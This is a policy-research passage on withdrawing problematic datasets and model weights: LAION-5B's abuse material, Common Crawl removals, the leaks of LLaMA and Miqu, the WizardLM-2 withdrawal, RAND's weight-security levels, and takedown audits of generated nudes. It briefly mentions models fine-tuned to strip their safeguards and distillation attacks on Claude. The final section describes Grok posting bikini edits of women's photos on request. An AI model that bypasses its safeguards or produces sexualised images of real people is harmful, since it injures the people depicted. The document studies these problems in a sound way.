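Luccioni and colleagues use "deprecation" to mean that a dataset's maker removes it or stops supporting it. They compared the deprecation of six datasets: DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, ImageNet, Tiny Images, MegaFace and HRT Transgender, a collection of links to YouTube videos. Three of the six disappeared from their websites without explanation. MegaFace's makers said that it had met its goals and was a burden to maintain, shortly after *The New York Times* had suggested that it might violate an Illinois privacy law. Only the makers of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets derived from Tiny Images, still remained in use without a systematic review.

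Luccioni and colleagues propose that anyone withdrawing a dataset should publish a report giving the reasons, a timetable, and a plan for ending access and dealing with derivatives. The report should also explain how users can appeal and who may still consult the data. Conferences would require authors to confirm that they had not used deprecated datasets without approval. The proposal keeps a restricted copy, rather than seeking full recall, because auditors may need to examine what went into models already in use, and historians or courts may need it too.

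The report needs a permanent location. Luccioni and colleagues suggest giving every dataset a digital object identifier (DOI), a fixed reference that still works when a web page moves or closes and can later lead to the withdrawal notice. They cite a finding that only about 3% of computer-vision datasets had a DOI. They also want a large conference or professional body to run a central register where researchers could check a dataset's status.

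They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary dataset of faces called FaceFeels. Its makers email everyone who downloaded it, ask them to stop using it, and get another site to replace its copy with a notice. They can email users because they required a university email address for each download and kept the list, although they did not ask what people wanted the data for. DukeMTMC's makers required no information from users, so they could not have done the same. Similarly, a DOI helps only if people cite it from the beginning. An orderly withdrawal therefore depends on records that the maker must keep from the first download.

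Peng and colleagues go further, recommending case-by-case approval for riskier datasets and explicit permission for new kinds of derivatives. Dataset makers told them that such duties would discourage people from doing work that already earns little credit. Neither proposal would stop someone willing to lie on a form or ignore an email.

*HABIT* (2026), a set of videos for training robots, covers withdrawal in its consent form. If one of the roughly ten people filmed withdraws before publication, the research team deletes all of that person's video, including backups. After publication, the team promises to remove the video from sites it controls within fourteen business days and leave it out of later versions. The form warns participants that nobody can recall copies others have already downloaded, so they can take this into account while they are still free to refuse.

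### LAION-5B

LAION gave users much clearer instructions than Microsoft or Duke had. The case began with *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), which set out to measure how much child sexual abuse material was in the data used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel compared fingerprints of the pictures with those of known material, then searched for similar pictures and used classifiers to find further candidates, which outside organisations checked. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that he found 3,226 suspected instances, of which the outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

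LAION learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, and complained that Stanford had known about the material for weeks or months. On 19 December 2023 it withdrew LAION-5B and an earlier dataset, LAION-400M. It posted a notice urging users to delete their copies or remove suspect links themselves. The researchers reported the pictures' web addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. This was a separate task because deleting a link from a dataset leaves the picture online.

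Between February and April 2024, LAION received lists of fingerprints from Thiel and two child-protection organisations and compared them with its own records. It could do this without opening any of the links because it had already fingerprinted the pictures in early 2023, to stop anyone from corrupting models trained on the dataset by replacing the picture at a listed address. Without those fingerprints, LAION would have had to download suspect pictures again, which would have been impossible for any already offline.

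In May, Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 more links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed the problem in only some of them but removed every match. On 30 August it published the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, without the 2,236 links that matched known or suspected abuse material. Anyone downloading it had to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

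LAION could not publish the 2,236 links to help people clean their old copies, because the list would have been a directory of abuse material. It also left tens of millions of other entries out of the new version, so comparing the two versions does not identify the suspect links.

A copy of DukeMTMC contains the footage itself, whereas LAION-5B contains only links to pictures. Its users do not possess the pictures until they download them, which they must do before training a model. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024) quotes the Stanford report's conclusion that anyone who had downloaded the pictures, even in late 2023, probably possessed thousands of illegal images.

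Publishing links preserves some control after release, because a link stops working when a website deletes the picture. But that control belongs to whoever runs each website, so it helps only if they act. LAION found it worrying that about a thousand links to already known material still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset. Publishing links also creates a problem for research, because two teams that download the pictures a year apart will train on different data.

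The cleaning could not catch abuse material that the child-protection organisations had not identified by July 2024. It also had no effect on models already trained on the old data, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, or on downloaded pictures whose holders did not run the comparison.

### Publishers and Common Crawl

Publishers, rather than the dataset's creators, asked for material to be removed from Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a non-profit that has archived public web pages since 2007, and many developers have trained language models on its archive. Alex Reisner investigated the removals for *The Atlantic* in an article published on 4 November 2025, which PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, describes in detail. *The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and a spokesperson said in November 2023 that Common Crawl had complied. Reisner found many of the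 articles still there. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, made a similar request in July 2024. In December 2024, a lawyer for Common Crawl told the Alliance that about 50% of its members' content was gone. Other publishers were told that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. But Reisner found large quantities of the publishers' material still in the archive, and the storage records suggested that nobody had modified a content file since 2016.

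Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that the organisation had misled publishers. Skrenta said the archive's file format prevents the organisation from editing files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Common Crawl instead leaves the disputed pages out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools.

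Reisner and Skrenta therefore agree that the old files remain unchanged, but they disagree about what publishers could reasonably have understood. A search of the public index for nytimes.com returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. Reisner found similarly wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had relied on the tool to conclude that its work was gone. Skrenta says the tool was never meant to confirm removal. That does not explain the percentages, and according to PPC Land he did not answer when Reisner asked where they came from.

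The obstacle is partly design and cost. Common Crawl could in principle publish replacement files without the disputed pages, but this would be a huge job for an archive of many petabytes. It would also be too late to remove the pages from datasets already derived from the archive. Developers have made more than 50 such training datasets, including Google's C4, and people have downloaded them tens of millions of times. Publishers can block the crawler to prevent further copying, but this doesn't affect pages it has already collected.

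The dispute continued in 2026. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, sent a legal letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it already had. Digital Content Next argues that Common Crawl should have obtained permission before copying anything, instead of expecting owners to opt out. Common Crawl has continued to publish, releasing an archive of 2.16 billion pages for October 2026.

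### The Kaggle stroke pictures

In 2026 Kaggle, a site where people share datasets, removed a collection of facial photographs that researchers had used to train software to detect strokes. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that many of the photographs showed people with Bell's palsy, a different condition that also causes one side of the face to droop, and that others showed celebrities, some of them on the red carpet.

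Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician, had told Kaggle months earlier that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but it stayed up. He then traced four of the photographs to an article in a Canadian dental journal. The journal complained about copyright, and by July Kaggle had taken the collection down. The page now returns an error without explanation. Kaggle says it notifies the person who uploaded a dataset, but it did not answer a question about how it informs users. A researcher with a saved copy could not learn from the page that the diagnoses were unreliable.

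On 29 June the journal *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper that had used the photographs. It later retracted two more that relied on flagged Kaggle datasets. At least two other papers using the photographs came out in 2026. Retraction Watch does not say whether they appeared before or after the takedown, so they are better evidence that researchers did not heed the warnings than that the takedown failed.

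Barnett had also questioned a separate table of patient data, the Stroke Prediction Dataset, which remains online. In a new preprint in July, researchers defended their use of it on the grounds that more than 100 articles had already used it. They took that figure from Barnett's work criticising the dataset.

Retracting a paper also does not reliably inform people who hold a copy of it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of academic papers for training language models, and estimated that it contained about 12,229 of them. The first check of the matching method failed, so the researchers tested it on 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct. For 79% of the confirmed papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% had at least one citation from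 a year or more after retraction, even though the database marked nearly all of them as retracted. Some of those citations may have been criticisms, but publishers' websites blocked much of the researchers' attempt to check.

### What citation counts miss

Companies rarely publish lists of their training data. Luccioni and colleagues point out that a firm can keep a deprecated dataset indefinitely and sell products based on it without citing it. Peng and colleagues searched online discussions for signs of commercial use and found 14 posts asking whether it was legal to use models trained on data licensed for non-commercial use. One person replied that more or less everyone assumed such licences did not apply to the models. Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that the uses most likely to affect the people in the photographs, such as surveillance, are the hardest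 to count.

A count of papers also gives every published use the same weight and leaves out unpublished ones. One police contractor training a tracking system on DukeMTMC-ReID may do more harm than fifty students testing a method on it, but a tracing study would count the students' fifty papers and miss the contractor, who published nothing.

The counts also do not show what would have happened without a withdrawal. The 73 recorded uses of DukeMTMC data in 2020 prove that use continued after the withdrawal, but the withdrawal may still have reduced it, because the counts do not include researchers who decided against using the data. The field was also growing, so use could have risen even if the withdrawal deterred many people. Some of the 2020 papers may describe experiments run before April 2019.

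A better estimate would need a comparison with a similar dataset that stayed online, such as Market-1501, which also consists of pedestrian pictures from a university campus. Suppose that the use of Market-1501 doubled between 2018 and 2020 while the use of DukeMTMC rose by half. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the withdrawal reduced DukeMTMC's use in 2020 by a quarter. But this would overstate the effect if some researchers switched from DukeMTMC to Market-1501, since each switch would lower one count and raise the other.

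## Case records of withdrawn and leaked model weights

Evidence on withdrawn weights comes mostly from individual cases rather than from counts of papers. Five cases between 2022 and 2024 drew enough attention to leave a usable record. Runway and Microsoft each published a model and then withdrew it, while models from Meta, NovelAI and Mistral leaked.

| Model | How the owner lost control | Time until copies spread | What the owner did | What remained |
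|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (images) | Runway published it in October 2022 | Immediately | Deleted its own page in August 2024 | Re-uploads, a copy on a second host, hundreds of derivatives |
| WizardLM-2 (text) | Microsoft researchers published it in April 2024 without a required test | Hours | Deleted it within hours | Re-uploads, and commercial hosting until November 2026 |
| LLaMA (text) | Meta gave it to approved researchers from February 2023, and someone posted it | About a week | Sent takedown notices | Torrent copies |
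| NovelAI's model (images) | An intruder copied it in October 2022 | Days | Announced the breach | Torrent copies and unlabelled derivatives |
| Miqu (text) | An employee of one of Mistral's customers posted it in January 2024 | Days | Asked for credit | Copies and derivatives |

### Models withdrawn after release

Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5 as soon as Runway, a New York company, published it there. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power to train the model, called the release a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, made the request public in *Report: Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, and Stability AI soon withdrew the request. During the dispute, a user quoted the licence, which grants everyone an irrevocable right to reproduce and distribute the model and its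 derivatives. If that user read the licence correctly, neither company could have made people delete their copies, even in the first week.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Child-safety researchers had criticised the model because its training data came from LAION-5B. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that it was downloaded from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the preceding month, more than any other image generator on the site. The article's writers had been asking why Hugging Face still hosted the model, and they thought their questions had prompted the removal. But in a statement quoted by ABC News, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and gave users no reason to delete their copies.

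By 7 September another account had put Stable Diffusion v1.5 back on Hugging Face. When a user complained in a forum thread that Runway's page was gone (aki0327, *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*), someone replied with the address of the re-upload. Other accounts also posted copies, including one whose *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes it as a mirror with no connection to Runway. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, kept its own copy and hundreds of derivatives. It told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

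Use of the model did decline. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face several months after the withdrawal. By November 2025 the main re-upload showed 2.36 million, well under half the August 2024 figure. The withdrawal may have contributed, since software that looked for Runway's page would have stopped working until someone changed the address. But the model was also getting old, and DeepInfra, which runs models for customers, replaced it with a newer one "due to low usage". Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, because they include repeated downloads by the same software.

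Microsoft researchers in Asia published the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. According to Slashdot, Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it could carry out harmful tasks such as producing violent content. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the researchers said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing because they had not released a model for months and did not know the new process.

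404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people who had already downloaded the model re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a hosting company that had begun offering the model, said interest surged after the withdrawal among people who assumed the model was toxic. In July 2026, more than two years later, one re-upload on Hugging Face, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, still had 9,808 downloads in a month. Customers could also rent access from hosting companies, including through OpenRouter, a service that connects the two. OpenRouter's listing, *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, shows no provider since 18 November 2026, 31 months after the withdrawal. The listing gives no reason, and anyone with the weights can still run the model.

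OctoAI had another company, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft's researchers had skipped. WizardLM-2 passed 96.5% of the tests meant to provoke insults, while the model it was derived from passed 75.6%. It failed two of 50 deliberate attacks, while the earlier model passed all 50. OctoAI had an interest in a good result because it was selling access to WizardLM-2. The overall scores it published are also unreliable, because one comparison model's total is lower than each of its category scores. Even so, the category results suggest that WizardLM-2 might have passed Microsoft's toxicity test. The researchers did not know this when they released the model, and they would have learned of a failure just as late. They said they could complete the test quickly, so a publishing system that refused to post weights without the board's approval would have delayed the release only slightly.

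The announcement of WizardLM-2 described three models. The re-upload's page links to a copy of the smallest but not of the middle one, which has 70 billion weights. Microsoft seems not to have posted the middle model before the withdrawal, so nobody outside the company had it and Microsoft could still withhold it.

### Models that leaked

On 24 February 2023, Meta began offering LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later someone posted a torrent of the whole package, containing four models with up to 65 billion weights each, on the message board 4chan. Users soon hosted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

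In one of these requests, on 20 March, an agent acting for Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about a single repository and alleged that most of the copies other users had made of it infringed Meta's rights to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, which it could do because it records which repositories users have copied from which. The notice had no effect on people sharing LLaMA by torrent, because they needed no host.

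In a June letter about the leak, two US senators accused Meta of vetting applicants too lightly and asked how many it had approved (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The number matters because a single dishonest recipient can leak the files. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of passing the files on, the chance of a leak would have been 63%. Better vetting reduces each person's chance, but the overall chance still rises with every new recipient. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead.

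In a June 2023 letter to Meta, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that LLaMA would write a message impersonating someone's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta had apparently relied on controlling access and built few safeguards into the weights, so the leaked copies had little protection to remove. The letter also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford University built from LLaMA and took offline soon after release because it gave false and troubling answers. Shutting down Stanford's own service did not stop other people from building chatbots from LLaMA. In July 2023, Meta made the leak less important by publishing a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

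NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and pictures, announced in October 2022 that an intruder had got into its code repositories. Its image model, which it had built from Stable Diffusion and launched only days earlier, was soon circulating by torrent. In the Hugging Face thread about version 1.5, one user argued that Stable Diffusion's licence therefore entitled everyone to copy NovelAI's model. The argument is doubtful, because a licence that allows a company to share derivatives does not require it to, but it gave people a reason to think their copies were legitimate. Hobbyists blended the leaked weights into other anime-style image models, often without recording where the weights came from, so nobody can reliably count the derivatives.

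In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of models hosted by the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. He asked the uploader to credit Mistral and did not demand removal. The company lost little by this because it had better models by then. Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file's origin. A developer that puts a different watermark in each partner's copy before sending it may be able to tell which partner leaked the model.

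Meta had a stronger legal claim than Runway or Microsoft, because it had never licensed LLaMA for public redistribution, whereas the re-uploaded WizardLM-2 carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Yet people could still get the model in all of these cases. LLaMA's restrictive licence helped Meta remove copies from GitHub, but Meta could not enforce it against people it could not identify.

### Variants that depict real people

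Image models have far more derivatives. Many are fine-tuned to produce pictures of one real person, and people commonly use them to make sexual images without that person's consent. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 variants on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People downloaded these 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 downloads each.

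The researchers then labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. About 2,080 depicted real people, of whom 96% were women. Civitai held more than nine times as many of these variants as Hugging Face. Some of the people depicted were not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Wagner and Cetinic, in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), reached a similar total of 33,804 from Civitai's own tags. After combining variants of the same person, they identified 8,243 individuals. This undercounts the people affected because their method could identify only those with a public record.

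Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5. Another company released a newer open image model that month, and Hawkins and colleagues link the rise to that release. In their sample, 29% of the newer model family's variants were of real people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants. Even a complete recall of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have left a better model available for the same purpose.

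One user had posted 975 of the 34,439 variants, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one. Closing the busiest accounts would have removed many variants, but it would not have stopped the roughly 1,400 people who each posted a single model, perhaps of someone they knew.

These two studies measure supply and downloads, which don't show how many abusive pictures resulted. Some downloaders may have made thousands of pictures and others none. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves and instead inferred each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description. The totals also leave out variants that people share privately.

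### After Civitai's ban

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws in the United States and Europe and pressure from payment processors. Civitai had previously banned sexual images of real people on its site but allowed models that could make them.

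Civitai deleted at least 50,000 variants, but users had begun saving them earlier that month, when the company first tightened its rules. Civitai then gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their models before deletion. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, where hundreds of people were coordinating the effort to preserve them. Civitai's advance notice helped them. Runway seems to have given no notice before it removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, but so many people already had the model that a re-upload appeared within nine days.

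About one in ten of the deleted variants had therefore reappeared on one large site. The true survival rate must be higher, since this count leaves out copies on other sites and on people's own computers. But the ban probably reduced casual use, because the re-uploads had generic names such as "Test model" and a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another host, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted models of celebrities after similar pressure, which left fewer places to post them. Payment processors can pressure companies that need income, but they have little influence over volunteers who exchange files for free.

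The generic names also made the models harder for moderators to find. However, Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with each file's digital fingerprint. A host with that list could use hash matching to recognise an unchanged re-upload under any name, but not an altered one. Hosts need to collect and share the fingerprints before deleting the originals, because they cannot easily compute them afterwards.

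It is less clear whether Hugging Face's rules covered the re-uploads. 404 Media found nothing in its policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people, and the company did not answer questions about them. Hawkins and colleagues, however, had thought that the policy's ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents probably applied to all such models.

Checking models before they are published may be more effective than deleting them later. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants on the site that were designed to make realistic pictures of children. When a site blocks an upload, other users cannot save copies from it, although the model's maker still has the file and can upload it elsewhere.

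### Cases that leave no record

The five cases became well known because copies spread. Journalists have little reason to cover a model that is withdrawn after 30 downloads and never reappears. If such withdrawals are common, the five cases make withdrawal look less effective than it usually is. The cases are still good evidence about popular models, which developers are also most likely to want to recall.

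The record of leaks is similarly incomplete. A company that stops an intruder may not announce it, and a thief who keeps the weights secret leaves nothing for the public to find. NovelAI's and Mistral's models became public because someone wanted to share them, whereas a government that stole a model for its own use would want to keep it secret. The known leaks are therefore weak evidence of how often weights are at risk or who usually takes them.

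People also rarely trace harm to a particular copy. A sexual picture made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally does not show whether the user got the model from Runway, a re-upload or a friend. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers struggle to track how such models spread and are used. The senators' letter lists Tinder profiles and automated conversations among LLaMA's early uses, but does not establish whether those users had leaked or authorised copies. Without that information, nobody can calculate how much harm a faster takedown would have prevented.

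### Known incidents in 2025 and 2026

No confirmed leak or theft of a leading developer's complete weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. The closest confirmed incident involved Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts and fine-tunes models for customers. According to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*, Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It began notifying customers the next day and said it had found no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. On 24 October attackers exploited a security failure at one of its cloud suppliers to break into a development machine. On 10 November Fireworks confirmed that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete sets of model weights.

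There is no report of those weights appearing in public, and incomplete weights may be useless without the missing parts. But the customers had limited control over the outcome, because the attackers went through a supplier of the customers' supplier. Fireworks' first announcement had also been reassuring, so a customer who relied on it would have learned a month late that its weights were in danger.

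Other incidents that sound like thefts of weights involved source code or model outputs instead. In March 2026 a packaging error caused Anthropic to publish 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers both this leak and Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US security agencies said in September that six Chinese companies had done this to several American models on a large scale. The technique, distillation, trains one model on another's answers. The copier never obtains the original weights. The developer can close the accounts it identifies, but it cannot retrieve answers already collected or undo the training of a model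 that learned from them.

Bengio and colleagues said they knew of no confirmed theft of weights, which is hard to reconcile with NovelAI's announcement unless they meant only the most capable models. Either way, the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, since the most skilled thieves would be the least likely to reveal themselves.

### Securing weights before anyone takes them

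Once weights leak, better security protects only the developer's other models. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels according to which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
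| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND's levels range from an amateur with a few days and about $1,000 to an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND identified 38 ways of attacking weights, in nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. One category is the misuse of existing credentials, which is how the Fireworks incident began.

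RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and limiting how much data can leave those systems. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take 100 days, during which the company might notice. Copying gpt-oss-120b's weights, which are about 65 gigabytes, would take less than a week. The limit is much less useful if employees keep other copies on ordinary machines.

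Leading companies seem to be around the middle of the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. At that level a company can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. The ratings come from anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot easily check them. If they are accurate, a government is the most likely to succeed in stealing the weights. There would then be no public copy for the developer to take down, and the government would have little reason to obey a court.

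A high security rating for the developer's own systems would not have prevented the LLaMA or Miqu leaks, since Meta and Mistral had already given the weights to other people. In such cases, the developer has to decide whether a partner needs the weights or could do the same work through hosted access. If the partner needs them, its security and that of any cloud company it uses matter as much as the developer's. For example, if a developer at level 4 sends its weights to a partner at level 2, the weights are protected only to level 2.

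Much of this work has to begin long before a model is ready. RAND expected the highest security level to take years to reach and to require help from governments, while a developer may train a new model in months. Training also produces intermediate versions of the weights, which a thief could take before the developer has finished testing the model or decided whether to release it.

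## Audits of attempts to remove generated media

People who want a generated picture of themselves taken down usually depend on the platform where somebody posted it. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted such pictures and then reported them to see what would happen.

Researchers used an AI model to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with facial-recognition software and reverse image searches that the faces matched no real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts on X, formerly Twitter. They then reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules prohibit.

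| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time from report to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | No removals |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X had a legal reason to treat copyright reports differently from reports of intimate pictures. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a platform can be liable for its users' copyright infringement unless it acts promptly on valid notices. In 2024 no federal law required platforms to remove intimate pictures.

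For each woman, X removed all the pictures reported for copyright infringement within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect about five decisions. The contrast is still hard to explain by chance. But the audit covered only one platform, and the posts averaged only eight views each, so the audit is weak evidence of how quickly platforms remove a picture that is already spreading.

Many victims cannot use the faster route, a copyright complaint. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman can complain about a stolen selfie but not about a picture of her that a stranger generated. X also forwards the complaint, with the complainant's name and street address, to the person who posted the picture.

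The audit measured how quickly X acts on a report, which is different from recall. The researchers waited 17 to 19 days before filing the copyright reports to see whether X would find the pictures unprompted, so even the pictures X removed had been online for more than two weeks. They cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. In an earlier trial, they posted the same picture twice and filed a copyright report about one of the posts. The duplicate stayed up, even when the same account had posted both.

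### How hash matching works

Platforms can find duplicates with hash matching. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity for adults whose intimate pictures others have shared or threatened to share, uses it as follows:

1. The victim selects the picture on her own device. Software shrinks it, discards the colour and turns the broad pattern of light and dark into a string of 256 ones and zeros, called a hash. The picture never leaves the device.
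2. StopNCII adds the hash to a list that it shares with participating companies.
3. When someone uploads a picture to one of those companies' services, the service computes its hash in the same way and counts how many of the 256 positions differ from each hash on the list.
4. If the difference is small enough, the service can block the upload or send it to a moderator.

Two hashes of this type commonly count as a match if they differ in at most 31 positions. Two random strings would differ in about 128 positions, give or take 8, so accidental matches should be very rare, although real photographs resemble each other more than random strings do. Resaving or shrinking a picture usually changes only a few positions. By contrast, the hashes that software uses to check whether a download is intact change completely if a single pixel changes.

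Cropping or mirroring a picture can push it over the limit, and Li and colleagues note that people can easily re-upload edited versions. Raising the limit would catch more of these versions but also block more innocent pictures. The method cannot recognise a newly generated picture because it is not yet on the list. It also misses pictures on services outside the scheme and in private messages that services do not scan. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that many generated nudes circulate in private groups as disappearing messages, where victims cannot find and report them.

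### The Take It Down Act

In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a crime in the United States to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), a platform must give victims a way to request removal and, within 48 hours of a valid request, remove the picture and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 for each violation.

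The law requires only "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies, and *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says it is unclear what that means. The duty may not cover a cropped copy. It also applies to each platform separately, so a woman whose picture appears on ten sites needs to make ten requests. In Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026), Qiwei Li, who led the X audit, says that victims still have to search for the pictures themselves and start again whenever one reappears on a new site.

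Critics expect platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for mistaken removals encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". If the FTC penalised every violation, refusing a request with a 1% chance of being valid would cost a platform about $530 on average, which is probably more than it earns from the picture. Pfefferkorn worries that people will use the law against trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech.

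Li concludes from the audit that platforms did little without legal pressure, as X ignored every report made under its own policy. Li also warns that a law requiring fast removal could lead platforms to take down other material.

The audit also supports the critics. The researchers filed the 25 successful copyright reports under invented identities with randomly generated addresses. US law generally gives no copyright to pictures made entirely by AI, but X removed all the reported pictures anyway. The DMCA lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, and makes people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages. The Take It Down Act's removal process has neither protection. Adding them would discourage some false requests without extending the deadline for genuine ones.

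### Enforcement in 2026

Most early evidence on compliance concerns procedures. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found a way to report generated nudes on all but Apple's App Store. Some of the reporting options were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account. Unlike Li and colleagues, Indicator did not test whether the platforms removed anything.

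The FTC opened a website for complaints on 19 May. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. The FTC objected that these companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. A company could fix that by adding a form while its software continued to make new pictures. The FTC also wrote that the letter is not a formal finding of a violation.

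Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests under the Act. But no lawsuit or fine against a platform over the 48-hour duty seems to have become public by early December 2026. On 23 September, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Britain is at a similar stage. Its communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

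Criminal penalties may push activity elsewhere instead of ending it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) examines three forums where people share deepfake pornography. It found that new US regulation did not suppress the activity, according to Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Cuevas and Ribeiro's study came out three months before the removal duty took effect, so it is evidence about the law's passage rather than about takedowns.

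### Grok

Late in December 2025, X began letting users edit photographs by asking Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Anyone could reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would publicly post the result below her own picture. X then had to stop Grok from making more of these pictures and remove those it had already posted.

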